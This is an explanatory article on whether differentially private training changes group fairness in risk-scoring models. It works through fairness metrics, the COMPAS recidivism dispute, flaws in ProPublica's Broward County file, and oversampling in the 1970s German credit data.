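# Fairness of recidivism and credit-scoring models trained with differential privacy: evidence from the COMPAS and German credit data

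## Risk scores, group fairness measures and differential privacy

A risk score estimates, from a person's record, how likely that person is to do something an institution wants to avoid. Courts use recidivism scores, which estimate the chance of a new arrest. Lenders use credit scores, which estimate the chance that a borrower will fail to repay. Statisticians fit both kinds of score to files of past cases, which contain facts most people would rather keep private, such as prior arrests and missed payments. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much anyone can learn about a single person in such a file from the model fitted to it. The guarantee requires adding random noise, which usually reduces accuracy, and the reduction may differ between men and women or between Black and white defendants. Much of the research on these differences in risk scoring uses two small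 public files: a table of defendants from Broward County, Florida, which journalists assembled to study a commercial score called COMPAS, and a set of 1,000 German credit records.

### What the scores predict and whom an error harms

COMPAS rates a defendant from 1 to 10, partly from a questionnaire that most defendants answer when they are booked into jail. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the vendor's guide describes the target as a new misdemeanour or felony within two years, and Broward County uses the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Other jurisdictions use the same family of scales differently. The *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study* concerns people on probation, and Michigan's *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) covers reports that judges read before sentencing, with one scale for arrest for a violent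 felony within three years. The files record arrests rather than offences, so someone who reoffends without being arrested is counted as not having reoffended.

A positive prediction here means that the model predicts the bad outcome, either rearrest or default. In court, a false positive is a person who would not have been rearrested but may be jailed until trial. In lending, it is a person who would have repaid the loan but does not get it. False negatives mostly harm someone else, either the victim of a new crime or the lender who loses the money, though a borrower who defaults is hardly better off for having received the loan.

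Most models output a probability, and someone must choose the cutoff above which a prediction counts as positive. Suppose a wrongful detention carries a loss of c₁, a missed rearrest carries a loss of c₂, and correct decisions carry none. Detaining a person whose probability of rearrest is p lowers the expected loss only if p·c₂ exceeds (1 − p)·c₁, which means p must exceed c₁/(c₁ + c₂). The cutoff therefore falls as a court gives more weight to missed rearrests. In an example on the Broward data, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) derives a cutoff of 0.15 from one set of weights, and detentions rise as a result. Every error rate below therefore depends on a value judgement as well as on a model.

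### The fairness measures, computed from one table

This example uses 300 invented defendants, 200 in group A and 100 in group B. The model gives each defendant a rearrest probability of either 0.60 or 0.20, and the cutoff is 0.50.

| | Rearrested, predicted positive (TP) | Rearrested, predicted negative (FN) | Not rearrested, predicted positive (FP) | Not rearrested, predicted negative (TN) | Total (n) |
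|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 200 |
| Group B | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 100 |

The group measures all come from these eight counts.

| Quantity | Formula | Group A | Group B | Difference | Name of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / n | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | |
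| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / n | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | Accuracy gap |
| Share predicted positive | (TP + FP) / n | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Demographic parity gap |
| Share of positive predictions that prove correct | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Predictive parity gap |

*Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (Naidu, 2026) defines the equalized odds gap as the larger of the gaps in false positive rate and true positive rate between groups. The true positive rate is one minus the false negative rate, so it is 0.80 in group A and 0.50 in group B. This gap of 0.30 is the larger of the two, so it is the equalized odds gap. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) uses false negative rates instead of true positive rates, which gives the same number.

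The accuracy gap is zero, but the model identifies 80 per cent of the people in group A who are later rearrested and only half of those in group B. At this cutoff, the model is right for 70 per cent of group B, whereas predicting "no rearrest" for everyone in the group would be right for 80 per cent.

Calibration concerns the predicted probabilities, not the yes-or-no predictions. A model is calibrated if, among people with a score of s, a share s have the outcome. Within a group g, the condition is Pr[Y = 1 | score = s, group = g] = s, where Y = 1 means rearrest. The invented model is perfectly calibrated over all 300 defendants. Of the 150 people who scored 0.60, 90 were rearrested, and of the 150 who scored 0.20, 30 were. But it is not calibrated within the groups. For scores of 0.60 and 0.20, the observed shares are 0.67 and 0.25 in group A and 0.33 and 0.14 in group B, so the scores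 understate the risk in A and overstate it in B. The New York study found expected and actual rearrest rates closely aligned across the ten score levels, which is overall calibration. Real scores can also be miscalibrated within groups. In Broward County, ProPublica found that 61.2 per cent of the men rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5 per cent of the women with the same rating.

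These measures need not agree. The two sides in the public dispute over COMPAS measured different quantities, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that these cannot both be equal across groups whose base rates differ. The meaning of a "positive" also varies between datasets. In the coding that *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) follows, a 1 in the Broward file is a prediction of recidivism, while a 1 in the German file marks an applicant as creditworthy. Swapping the labels leaves the accuracy, demographic parity and equalized odds gaps unchanged, but it changes the predictive parity gap because that measure then describes the other set of predictions. In the invented table, the gap falls from 0.33 to 0.11. Comparing predictive parity gaps between studies therefore requires checking the coding first.

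### The guarantee and a noisy count

Let M be a procedure that involves some randomness and takes a dataset as its input; it might compute a count or train a model. Let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, meaning that one is the other with a single person's record added or removed. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

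*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), an updated version of the 2006 paper that introduced differential privacy, defines it with δ = 0. The number ε is the privacy budget. One person's presence in the data can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and 2.72 at ε = 1. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) gives ε = 10 as the usual ceiling in deep learning, where the maximum factor is about 22,000.

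The parameter δ allows for some chance that the privacy guarantee fails. In the worst case that Ponomareva and colleagues consider, a procedure exposes each record outright with probability δ, so the expected number of people exposed in a dataset of n records is δn. This is why δ should be far below 1/n. For the 7,214 defendants in ProPublica's error tables, δ = 0.00001 gives an expected 0.07 people exposed.

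Some researchers instead define neighbours as datasets that differ by the replacement of one record with another. A replacement amounts to one removal plus one addition, so the same ε then gives a guarantee roughly twice as strong. Models from two studies that both report ε = 1 may therefore not provide the same protection.

The amount of noise a procedure needs depends on its sensitivity, which is the largest change that one person can cause in the true answer. For a quantity f, this is the maximum of |f(D) − f(D′)| over all neighbouring pairs D and D′. A count has sensitivity 1. Dwork and colleagues prove that adding noise from the Laplace distribution (symmetric, with a sharp peak at zero) gives ε-differential privacy if the scale of the noise is the sensitivity divided by ε. For a count, the noise has standard deviation √2/ε.

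Suppose a court wants to publish how many members of each invented group were rearrested, 100 of 200 in group A and 20 of 100 in group B, and the group sizes are already public. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 and stays within 3 of zero 95 per cent of the time. Group B's published count will then usually fall between 17 and 23, which gives a base rate between 0.17 and 0.23. At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is 14 and the 95 per cent range is 30 either way. Group B's count can then fall anywhere from −10 to 50, which is too wide a range to be useful. Group A's count runs from 70 to 130, which gives a base rate between 0.35 and 0.65, imprecise but still somewhat informative. The noise distribution is the same for both groups, but the error in group B's rate is typically twice as large because group B has half as many people.

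Training a model is more complicated than counting, and group size turns out to be only part of the story there.

### Membership inference

Differential privacy most directly limits membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a given person's record was in the training data. Revealing membership alone can be damaging, since everyone in the Broward file has been arrested. A simple version of the attack guesses "member" whenever the model's error on a record is unusually small, because models tend to fit the records they trained on better than new ones. Naidu applies a known bound to each group separately, under which this attack's advantage over guessing cannot exceed the difference between the model's accuracy on training data and on new data. A model that memorises one group more than another may therefore expose that group more.

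Differential privacy bounds every such attack, including ones nobody has thought of. When δ is zero, an attacker's detection rate can be at most e^ε times the false-alarm rate. An attacker who tolerates 5 per cent false alarms can detect at most 14 per cent of members at ε = 1, and at most 5.5 per cent at ε = 0.1. At ε = 5, which Demelius and colleagues use for most of their experiments, the bound rules out almost nothing. The practical risk is probably lower, because the bound holds even against an attacker who already knows every record but one. In *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that a large ε often protects far better than the formula suggests against attackers with more realistic knowledge.

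Differential privacy does not stop a model from drawing unfavorable conclusions about someone. If people with two missed payments often default, a private model can learn that and reject an applicant with two missed payments, whether or not that applicant's record was in the training data. Dwork and colleagues treat learning such general facts as the purpose of the analysis. A model can therefore be private in this sense without treating people fairly, and the reverse is also possible.

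### Where the noise enters

A trusted organisation that holds the true records can add the noise during training. It runs a modified algorithm, most often differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which limits each person's influence on every model update and adds noise to the total. Ponomareva and colleagues call this by far the most common approach.

Noise can also be added to the records before anyone collects them. In randomised response, an old survey technique, each person's yes or no is kept or flipped at random, so the collector never holds a reliable answer about anybody. With ε = 1, the true answer is kept with probability 0.73. This needs no trusted organisation, but an estimate of the number of rearrests among the 100 people in group B would have a standard deviation of about 9.6, compared with 1.4 for the noisy count above.

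With private synthetic data, a trusted organisation fits a statistical model of the whole file under differential privacy, samples artificial records from it, and hands those out. Anyone may then train an ordinary model on them, since nothing computed from a private output can weaken the guarantee. (Noise can also go into the answers of a finished model, but then users may ask for only a limited number of predictions.)

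The choice among these routes affects fairness testing as well as privacy. Adding noise during training leaves the test records unchanged, so an auditor who has them can compute every measure in the table above from true outcomes. Randomised or synthetic records may contain wrong outcomes or even wrong group labels, so an auditor who has only these records will also get the gaps between groups wrong.

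### Separating old unfairness from new

A gap between groups in a private model may already have existed in the ordinary model, trained on the same data without noise, or the noise may have produced it. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, imagines a recidivism model whose false positive rates differ between two groups by 0.03 without privacy and by 0.10 at ε = 1. Someone who saw only the private model would attribute the whole 0.10 to privacy, or perhaps none of it, when privacy added 0.07.

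Suppose the invented table describes the ordinary model, and that a private version, applied to the same people, produces 78 true positives, 22 false negatives, 42 false positives and 58 true negatives in group A, and 8 true positives, 12 false negatives, 28 false positives and 52 true negatives in group B.

| Measure | Ordinary model | Private model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, group A | 0.70 | 0.68 | −0.02 |
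| Accuracy, group B | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Accuracy gap | 0.00 | 0.08 | +0.08 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0.30 | 0.38 | +0.08 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.30 | 0.24 | −0.06 |

In the invented model, privacy creates the accuracy gap and widens an equalized odds gap that mostly existed already. Near and Darais (2023) warn of both effects in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which says some private techniques can "create or magnify" bias. The demographic parity gap narrows, so privacy looks like an improvement on that measure alone. It narrows mainly because the private model wrongly flags 28 members of group B, compared with 20 for the ordinary model.

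So the question to put to any experiment is how much each group's results change when a private model replaces an ordinary one, and whether the change differs between groups. Fioretto, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks*, express it in terms of loss, the penalty that training tries to make small. For group g the excess loss is

R(g) = E[L(θ̃; D_g)] − L(θ*; D_g),

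where D_g stands for the group's records, θ* for the ordinary model and θ̃ for the private one. The E is an average over the randomness of private training, since two runs on the same data give two different models and a single run proves little. Noise treats the groups alike, in this sense, when R(g) is the same for all of them. That is a weaker property than fairness. A private model that copied every prediction of an unfair ordinary model would have an excess loss of zero in every group, and it would be exactly as unfair as before, which is why a test should report the gaps of both models as well as the difference.

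The comparison also depends on the choice of ordinary and private models. Demelius and colleagues note that researchers commonly take training settings that suit the ordinary model, such as the learning rate, and reuse them for the private one. Some of the harm that researchers attribute to noise in such experiments may therefore come from settings that suit the private model poorly.

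## What the COMPAS dispute showed and how far its data can serve as a benchmark

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), published by ProPublica, reported that the COMPAS score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed the score, rejected the analysis. Both sides' figures were correct, and they could still disagree because of an arithmetic constraint that applies to every risk model, whether or not it is trained with differential privacy. ProPublica also published its data, and researchers began to train their own models on it, although the data is much less suited to that use than to the original dispute.

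### What each side measured

ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request, kept the 11,757 whom Broward County had scored before trial, and searched public records for their later arrests up to 1 April 2016. It compared error rates for 7,214 of them. ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more, which the vendor calls medium or high, as a prediction of rearrest. Rearrest meant being arrested and booked into jail for a new offence, which excludes traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

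| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, score 5–10 (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, score 1–4 (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, score 5–10 (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, score 1–4 (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Share of positive predictions that prove correct | 63.0% | 59.1% |

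ProPublica stressed the error rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a score of 5 or more. Among people who were arrested again, nearly half of the white defendants and just over a quarter of the Black defendants had scored below 5. The size of the gap depends on the cutoff. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as positive, the false positive rates fell to 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants, so the difference shrank but the ratio grew.

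According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019), an economist's re-examination of the file, Northpointe looked instead at how often each label was wrong. Among defendants with a score of 5 or more, 63 per cent of the Black group and 59 per cent of the white group were arrested again, so the label was about equally accurate for both. The low-risk label fits the company's argument less well, because 35 per cent of the Black defendants who had it were arrested again, compared with 29 per cent of the white defendants.

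The two measures matter to different people. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to be arrested again, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high score anyway.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two measures are tied together by the base rate. Take a group of n people with base rate p. Of the pn people who have a new arrest, the score flags a share 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate, so TP = pn(1 − FNR). Of the (1 − p)n people who do not, it flags a share FPR, the false positive rate, so FP = (1 − p)n·FPR. Write PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of positive predictions that prove correct, TP/(TP + FP). Then FP/TP = (1 − PPV)/PPV. Substituting the two counts and solving for FPR gives

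FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The Broward figures satisfy this exactly, as they must.

| Factor | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 | 1.63 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 | 0.85 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 | 1.38 |
| FPR (product of the three) | 0.448 | 0.235 | 1.91 |

Suppose a score of 5 or more had meant the same chance of a new arrest for both groups, and the false negative rates had also been equal, with both quantities at their averages over all 7,214 defendants. The false positive rates would still have been 0.42 for Black defendants and 0.26 for white defendants, because the base rates differ. If Northpointe had instead equalised both error rates at their averages, a score of 5 or more would have meant a 67 per cent chance of a new arrest for a Black defendant and a 56 per cent chance for a white one, so the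 score would have failed the company's own measure of fairness. When base rates differ, no score can equalise all three quantities unless it produces no false positives.

The gap in false positive rates can still cause harm, which Chouldechova calculates for a simple policy in which a high score adds a fixed penalty. Among defendants who do not reoffend, the average penalty is higher for Black defendants than for white defendants by the fixed penalty multiplied by the gap. If a high score meant 30 more days in jail, the difference would be 6.4 days per person on the Broward figures. Serious criminal records do not fully explain the gap, since it persists among people charged only with misdemeanours, at each level of prior record.

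The identity holds for any yes-or-no classifier, including one trained with differential privacy. Readers can use it to check a paper, because the error rates, base rate and predictive value reported for a group must satisfy it. It also means that an ordinary model trained on this file will almost certainly show a gap between groups on at least one measure, even without added noise.

### The same conflict without a cutoff

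Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan reached a related result at about the same time in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Their result concerns the predicted probabilities themselves, so moving the cutoff cannot avoid it. They show that a score can meet three conditions at once only if the two groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The score must be calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome must get the same average score in both groups, and so must people who do not have it.

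The proof is short. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it, each the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, and therefore x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p).

If y is below 1, two groups can have the same x and y only if p/(1 − p) is also the same for both. In the Broward file, p/(1 − p) is 1.06 for one group and 0.65 for the other, so the two groups could share x and y only under perfect prediction, where y = 1 and x = 0.

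Because COMPAS scores are not probabilities, Chouldechova tests a weaker condition, that people with the same score have the same chance of a new arrest whatever their race. She finds that the score "appears to adhere well" to it. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) compared the time to rearrest of Black and white defendants within each risk group. It found no significant difference over short periods, but after about nine months a difference emerged in the low-risk group, and it persisted among people with identical scores. Whether the score meets this standard therefore depends partly on how long defendants are followed, and a study could have found it fair at six months but unfair at two years.

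### Auditing the vendor's score and training a new model

Both sides in the dispute audited a finished product by comparing its scores with outcomes, without training a model. A study of differentially private training usually sets the vendor's score aside and fits a new model to predict rearrest from the other columns, such as age, sex, race, prior offences and the degree of the charge.

A new model trained on the Broward file is not a copy of COMPAS. The vendor's survey has more than 130 questions, some of which staff answer from official records, and Barenstein notes that both the COMPAS model and the data behind it are proprietary. Results from training on the Broward file with differential privacy therefore do not show whether COMPAS is fair, or how its error rates would change if the company retrained it that way.

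Some studies keep the vendor's score as an input. The new model then inherits whatever the vendor's model learned from earlier defendants elsewhere, but the privacy guarantee covers only the people in the Broward County data. Other studies use the score as the outcome to predict, so their models learn to imitate COMPAS. Comparing error rates across studies therefore requires checking which column each model predicts.

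### Arrests in place of offences

The COMPAS data record arrests in place of offences, and Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, point out that the resulting error probably varies with race, because policing differs between neighbourhoods. If police caught the same share of reoffenders in every group, the main effect would be to understate reoffending everywhere. The paper cites evidence that the chance of an offence leading to an arrest varies with race even for violent crime, which researchers had proposed as a less biased measure.

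Unequal arrest rates among reoffenders could alone produce the gap in recorded base rates. Suppose 60 per cent of both Black and white defendants reoffend, and police arrest 85 per cent of the Black reoffenders and 65 per cent of the white ones. The recorded base rates would then be 51 and 39 per cent, as they are in the COMPAS file. Nobody knows the real detection rates, and they cannot be estimated from the file. The impossibility results apply to recorded arrests in any case, but they apply to offending only if the true reoffending rates also differ, and nobody has measured whether they do.

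Some of the "false positives" in the tables above are also people who did reoffend but were not caught. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue from this that a model can become less accurate at predicting arrests without becoming less accurate at predicting crime. This can happen when an adjustment shifts predictions in a direction that offsets the bias in arrests. Privacy noise is not designed to offset that bias, so without further evidence we should not assume that a loss of accuracy after private training affects only the prediction of arrests.

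### The misapplied two-year cutoff

ProPublica also made an error in building the table, which is easier to correct. The arrest records end on 1 April 2016, so anyone scored after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up. Barenstein found that the journalists had dropped such people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one. As a result, the file contains 998 extra people, all of them rearrested. Removing them leaves 6,216 defendants and lowers the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent.

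| | Black, published file | Black, corrected file | White, published file | White, corrected file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| False positive rate | 0.448 | 0.448 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| False negative rate | 0.280 | 0.279 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| Share of positive predictions that prove correct | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
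| Accuracy | 0.638 | 0.624 | 0.670 | 0.689 |

Correcting the error does not change the false positive rates, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, and the error added none of those. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. Barenstein also describes accuracy as little affected, which is true overall (0.654 against 0.658). But accuracy falls for Black defendants and rises for white defendants, so the gap widens from about 0.03 to 0.065. A study that reports accuracy gaps on the uncorrected file starts from the wrong baseline.

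The correction also shows that the file is poorly suited to measuring a loss of accuracy. Predicting "no rearrest" for everybody is right for 55 per cent of the published file and 64 per cent of the corrected one. The COMPAS score is right for 66 per cent of the corrected file, and for white defendants it is slightly less accurate than the constant prediction, at 69 per cent against 70. If noise reduced a model of similar quality to predicting "no rearrest" for everyone, the model would lose only two points of accuracy overall, and its equalized odds gap would fall to zero because nobody would get a positive prediction. The private model would then appear very fair, with little loss of accuracy.

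The error affects probabilities too. A model that fits the published file well estimates that about 45 per cent of defendants are arrested again, and a test on held-out rows from the same file will confirm that rate because those rows contain the same error. For the next 1,000 similar defendants, the model would predict about 90 rearrests too many. Including the score date as an input can also mislead the model. Everyone in the published file who was scored after the cutoff date has a new arrest, so the model can pick up a pattern that comes only from how the file was built.

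### One name for several files

Papers that say they use "the COMPAS dataset" may be analyzing different sets of defendants. ProPublica started with 11,757 pretrial defendants. It lost 756 for no reason that Barenstein could find and another 670 because they lacked usable case information. It then applied the faulty two-year rule, which left 7,214. For its regressions, it also required a charge within 30 days of the score, to be reasonably sure which case the score belonged to, which left 6,172.

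| Rows | Who is included | New arrest within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7,214 | ProPublica's two-year file | 45.1% |
| 6,172 | The same file, limited to people with a matching charge | 45.5% |
| 6,216 | The two-year file without the 998 people kept in error | 36.2% |

The last two versions are easy to confuse because they are nearly the same size, but their base rates differ by nine points. The rate of 45.5 per cent suggests that the filter for matching charges does nothing to remove the cutoff error. Other papers report 5,915 or 5,050 rows. Neither number matches the count of Black and white defendants in ProPublica's samples (6,150 of 7,214 and 5,278 of 6,172), so these papers must apply their own filters. Unless a paper lists its filters, readers cannot tell whether its results differ from another paper's because of the privacy method or because of the rows used.

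Every version of the data has smaller faults unless someone repairs them. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and in a sample of 400 it found that 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong, plus or minus 1.8 points. At that rate, about 270 people in the two-year file would be matched incorrectly. Barenstein adds that the age column gives ages in April 2016, not at the time of the score, and that the file may miss arrests in other states. The race column follows the sheriff's office, which treats Hispanic as a race. Bao and colleagues report that in other criminal justice data, officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people they designated as Black. The same inconsistency in the COMPAS data would affect fairness tests that use the race column to define groups.

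### The case against the file as a benchmark, and the case for it

Bao and colleagues think that cleaning the data better would not solve the problem, partly because the label fits the decision badly. The decision is whether to release a defendant before trial, but the two-year follow-up includes arrests after the case has closed. The law allows detention before trial on only a few grounds, chiefly the risk of flight and of violent crime, whereas the general recidivism label covers any new offence that led to a booking. Angwin and colleagues note that this includes misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence.

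They also object that a prediction is only one step towards a decision. Judges can ignore a score, and some studies suggest that they do so more often for Black defendants. Jurisdictions choose their own thresholds, so across different instruments "high risk" can mean a predicted chance of rearrest from 10 to 42 per cent. A smaller gap in a model's error rates may therefore have no effect on court decisions. Researchers who know the data only as a table can also make basic mistakes. One co-author had repeatedly reviewed manuscripts that treated a high-risk prediction as the desirable outcome because the dataset codes it as "positive". The group recommends that researchers stop using criminal justice data as generic examples and use well-designed simulations instead.

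Many researchers have kept using the file anyway. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, a 2022 survey, says the file was extremely useful in drawing attention to the problem but has several limitations as an all-purpose benchmark. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticisms by Bao and colleagues but still reports results on the file, purely as a technical comparison with an earlier method that had used it. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses it as a case study. A shared dataset makes new methods easier to judge only if every paper uses the same rows, and papers that use this file do not all do so.

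Privacy research has a better argument of its own. It compares two models on the same people, so one might hope that errors in the data affect both models alike and cancel out. They cancel only in part. Suppose a model is right about the true outcome for a share a of a group, and the file records the wrong outcome for a share η of the group, independently of the prediction. The prediction matches the file if both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

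a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η = η + (1 − 2η)a.

Any change in a is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2η. If privacy lowers true accuracy by 0.10 in both groups, and the recorded outcomes are wrong for about 5 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other, the measured losses are 0.09 and 0.06. The group with the worse records appears to lose less accuracy, although the true losses are equal. Missed arrests produce errors in only one direction, so the real distortion is more complicated, but there is no reason to expect it to disappear. Comparing the private model with the ordinary one removes much of the problem with the labels, but not all of it.

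Ordinary training is also less stable on this file than most researchers assume. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) found that individual models trained on it had "radically different group-specific error rates". Combining many models reduced the gap between groups' false positive rates to 1.8–3 percentage points, well below what much of the literature reports. None of these models was private, so a researcher who compares one private model with one ordinary model could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the privacy noise.

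### Bias in the data and bias from the model

Even without differential privacy, a model can widen the differences between groups in its training data. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tried to measure how much of the bias comes from the data and how much from the model. They trained a logistic regression on data from ProPublica and compared how often Black people and everyone else fell into the high-risk class. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as everyone else to be in that class in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions.

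The article expresses these figures as ratios of the other group's share to the Black group's, where 1 would mean equal treatment. The ratio is 0.4821 for the data and 0.3755 for the model, so the shortfall from 1 grows by 20.58 per cent, from 0.518 to 0.625. The article concludes that 79.42 per cent of the model's bias comes from the dataset and 20.58 per cent from the model. This is a mistake, because 20.58 per cent is the growth relative to the data's disparity, not a share of the model's. The model added 0.107 of the final 0.625, which is 17 per cent, and the data account for the other 83 per cent.

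The label in this part of the study is the vendor's score, and the paper states that this dataset cannot show who reoffended. To test predictions against actual rearrests, the study switches to a file with 6,216 rows, after fixing the cutoff error. The 83 per cent is therefore disparity in the COMPAS scores, and the 17 per cent is disparity added by a regression trained to reproduce them. The study also estimates that being Black raises a person's score by 12 to 19 per cent with other characteristics held equal. But the variables in its appendix do not include the number of prior arrests, one of the most obvious alternative explanations.

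Part of the growth may come from turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions. If 60 per cent of the people with a certain combination of characteristics are labelled high-risk, a classifier with a cutoff of 0.50 will label all of them high-risk, so a group in which that combination is common will be flagged more often than it is in the data.

The basic idea is still useful for privacy research, because a study can report the disparity in the labels alongside the disparities in the ordinary and private models' predictions.

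The dataset in the article has 60,789 rows, split evenly between scores for recidivism, violence and failure to appear, so a single assessment takes up three rows. This affects privacy because differential privacy protects whatever the analyst treats as one record. If that is a row, training with ε = 1 gives a person with three rows a guarantee of only ε = 3. ProPublica's two-year file avoids this problem because it has one row per defendant.

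### What a privacy study may claim

The COMPAS file can support a claim about training methods. A careful claim would report how much a given method at a given ε raised the false positive rate for Black and for white defendants on the corrected 6,216 rows, compared with an equally well-tuned ordinary model and averaged over many runs. It would also include a baseline that predicts "no rearrest" for everyone, and list the filters so that others could rebuild the same table. The file is reasonably suited to showing that a harm can occur, since one well-documented case is enough, but poorly suited to showing that a method is safe, because a model this close to the constant prediction has little accuracy to lose.

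The results do not apply to COMPAS itself, to offending as distinct from arrest, or to how judges would use the predictions. They come from one Florida county in 2013 and 2014, and a larger training set would usually need less noise relative to its size for the same ε. The experiments also collect no evidence about bail decisions, so they cannot show whether private training would make those decisions fairer or less fair. Because the records are already public, training a private model on them protects no one in the dataset. The experiment can only estimate how much the same protection would worsen a model trained on an agency's confidential records, and the estimate is more reliable the more closely those records resemble Broward County's.

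## The German credit data, its replacements and the rules on lending data

The 2022 survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* lists the German credit dataset, which covers lending, and the COMPAS dataset, which covers criminal justice, among the three most popular datasets in fairness research. The German dataset is small and half a century old, and researchers often misread one of its columns as the borrower's sex. Better data are hard to find, partly because US law stops most lenders from recording race.

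### A sample of loans from the 1970s

The file describes 1,000 loans from 1973 to 1975. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data, lists 700 borrowers who kept to their contracts and 300 who did not. The 20 predictors include the length of the loan, the borrower's savings and whether the borrower had a landline. Everyone in the file received a loan, so it contains nothing about the applicants the bank turned away. A model trained on it learns to predict repayment only from borrowers the bank approved, but a lender would apply the model to everyone who asks for credit.

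The loan amounts were also transformed, in a way that kept their order, and the original figures are lost. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, use the file to compare lending policies by expected profit, calculated from interest and losses on default. A profit calculated from the transformed amounts would not be in actual marks.

*German Credit dataset* (Hofmann, 1994) also includes a cost table, which sets the cost of accepting a bad borrower at 5 and the cost of refusing a good one at 1. On these figures, refusing all 1,000 loans costs less (700) than granting them all (1,500). This odd result comes from the way the sample was drawn.

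### How oversampling distorts the probabilities

The sample includes a much larger share of the bank's bad loans than of its good ones. This gives researchers enough bad loans to study, but it makes the base rate of 30 per cent artificial. Suppose that only 5 per cent of the bank's loans really went bad. If selection depended only on whether a loan went bad, Bayes' rule gives, for a borrower with any set of characteristics,

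odds in the file = (a/b) × true odds,

where the odds are p/(1 − p), a is the fraction of bad loans that entered the sample and b is the fraction of good ones. Here a/b = (0.30/0.70)/(0.05/0.95), or about 8.1. A model that fits the file perfectly would then be badly wrong about the bank's actual borrowers.

| Probability of a bad loan according to the model | True probability |
|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.02 |
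| 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 |

Anyone who knows the true rate can correct the model's odds by dividing them by a/b. If the rate is public, this uses none of the privacy budget, but the file does not contain the rate.

Oversampling does not alter the equalized odds gap, because false positive rates are calculated only from good loans and true positive rates only from bad ones. It does affect the other fairness measures, which depend on the mix of good and bad loans. For example, a model that flags half of the bad loans and 15 per cent of the good ones flags a larger share of all loans when a higher proportion of them are bad.

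| Measure | In the file (30% bad) | At the bank (5% bad) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy of predicting "good" for everyone | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Share predicted positive | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Share of positive predictions that prove correct | 0.59 | 0.15 |

The model is more accurate than the constant prediction in the file, but would be 12 percentage points less accurate than it at the bank. The apparent effect of privacy on accuracy also differs between the two. If noise lowered the true positive rate by 0.10 and raised the false positive rate by 0.02, accuracy would fall by 4.4 points in the file but by 2.4 points at the bank.

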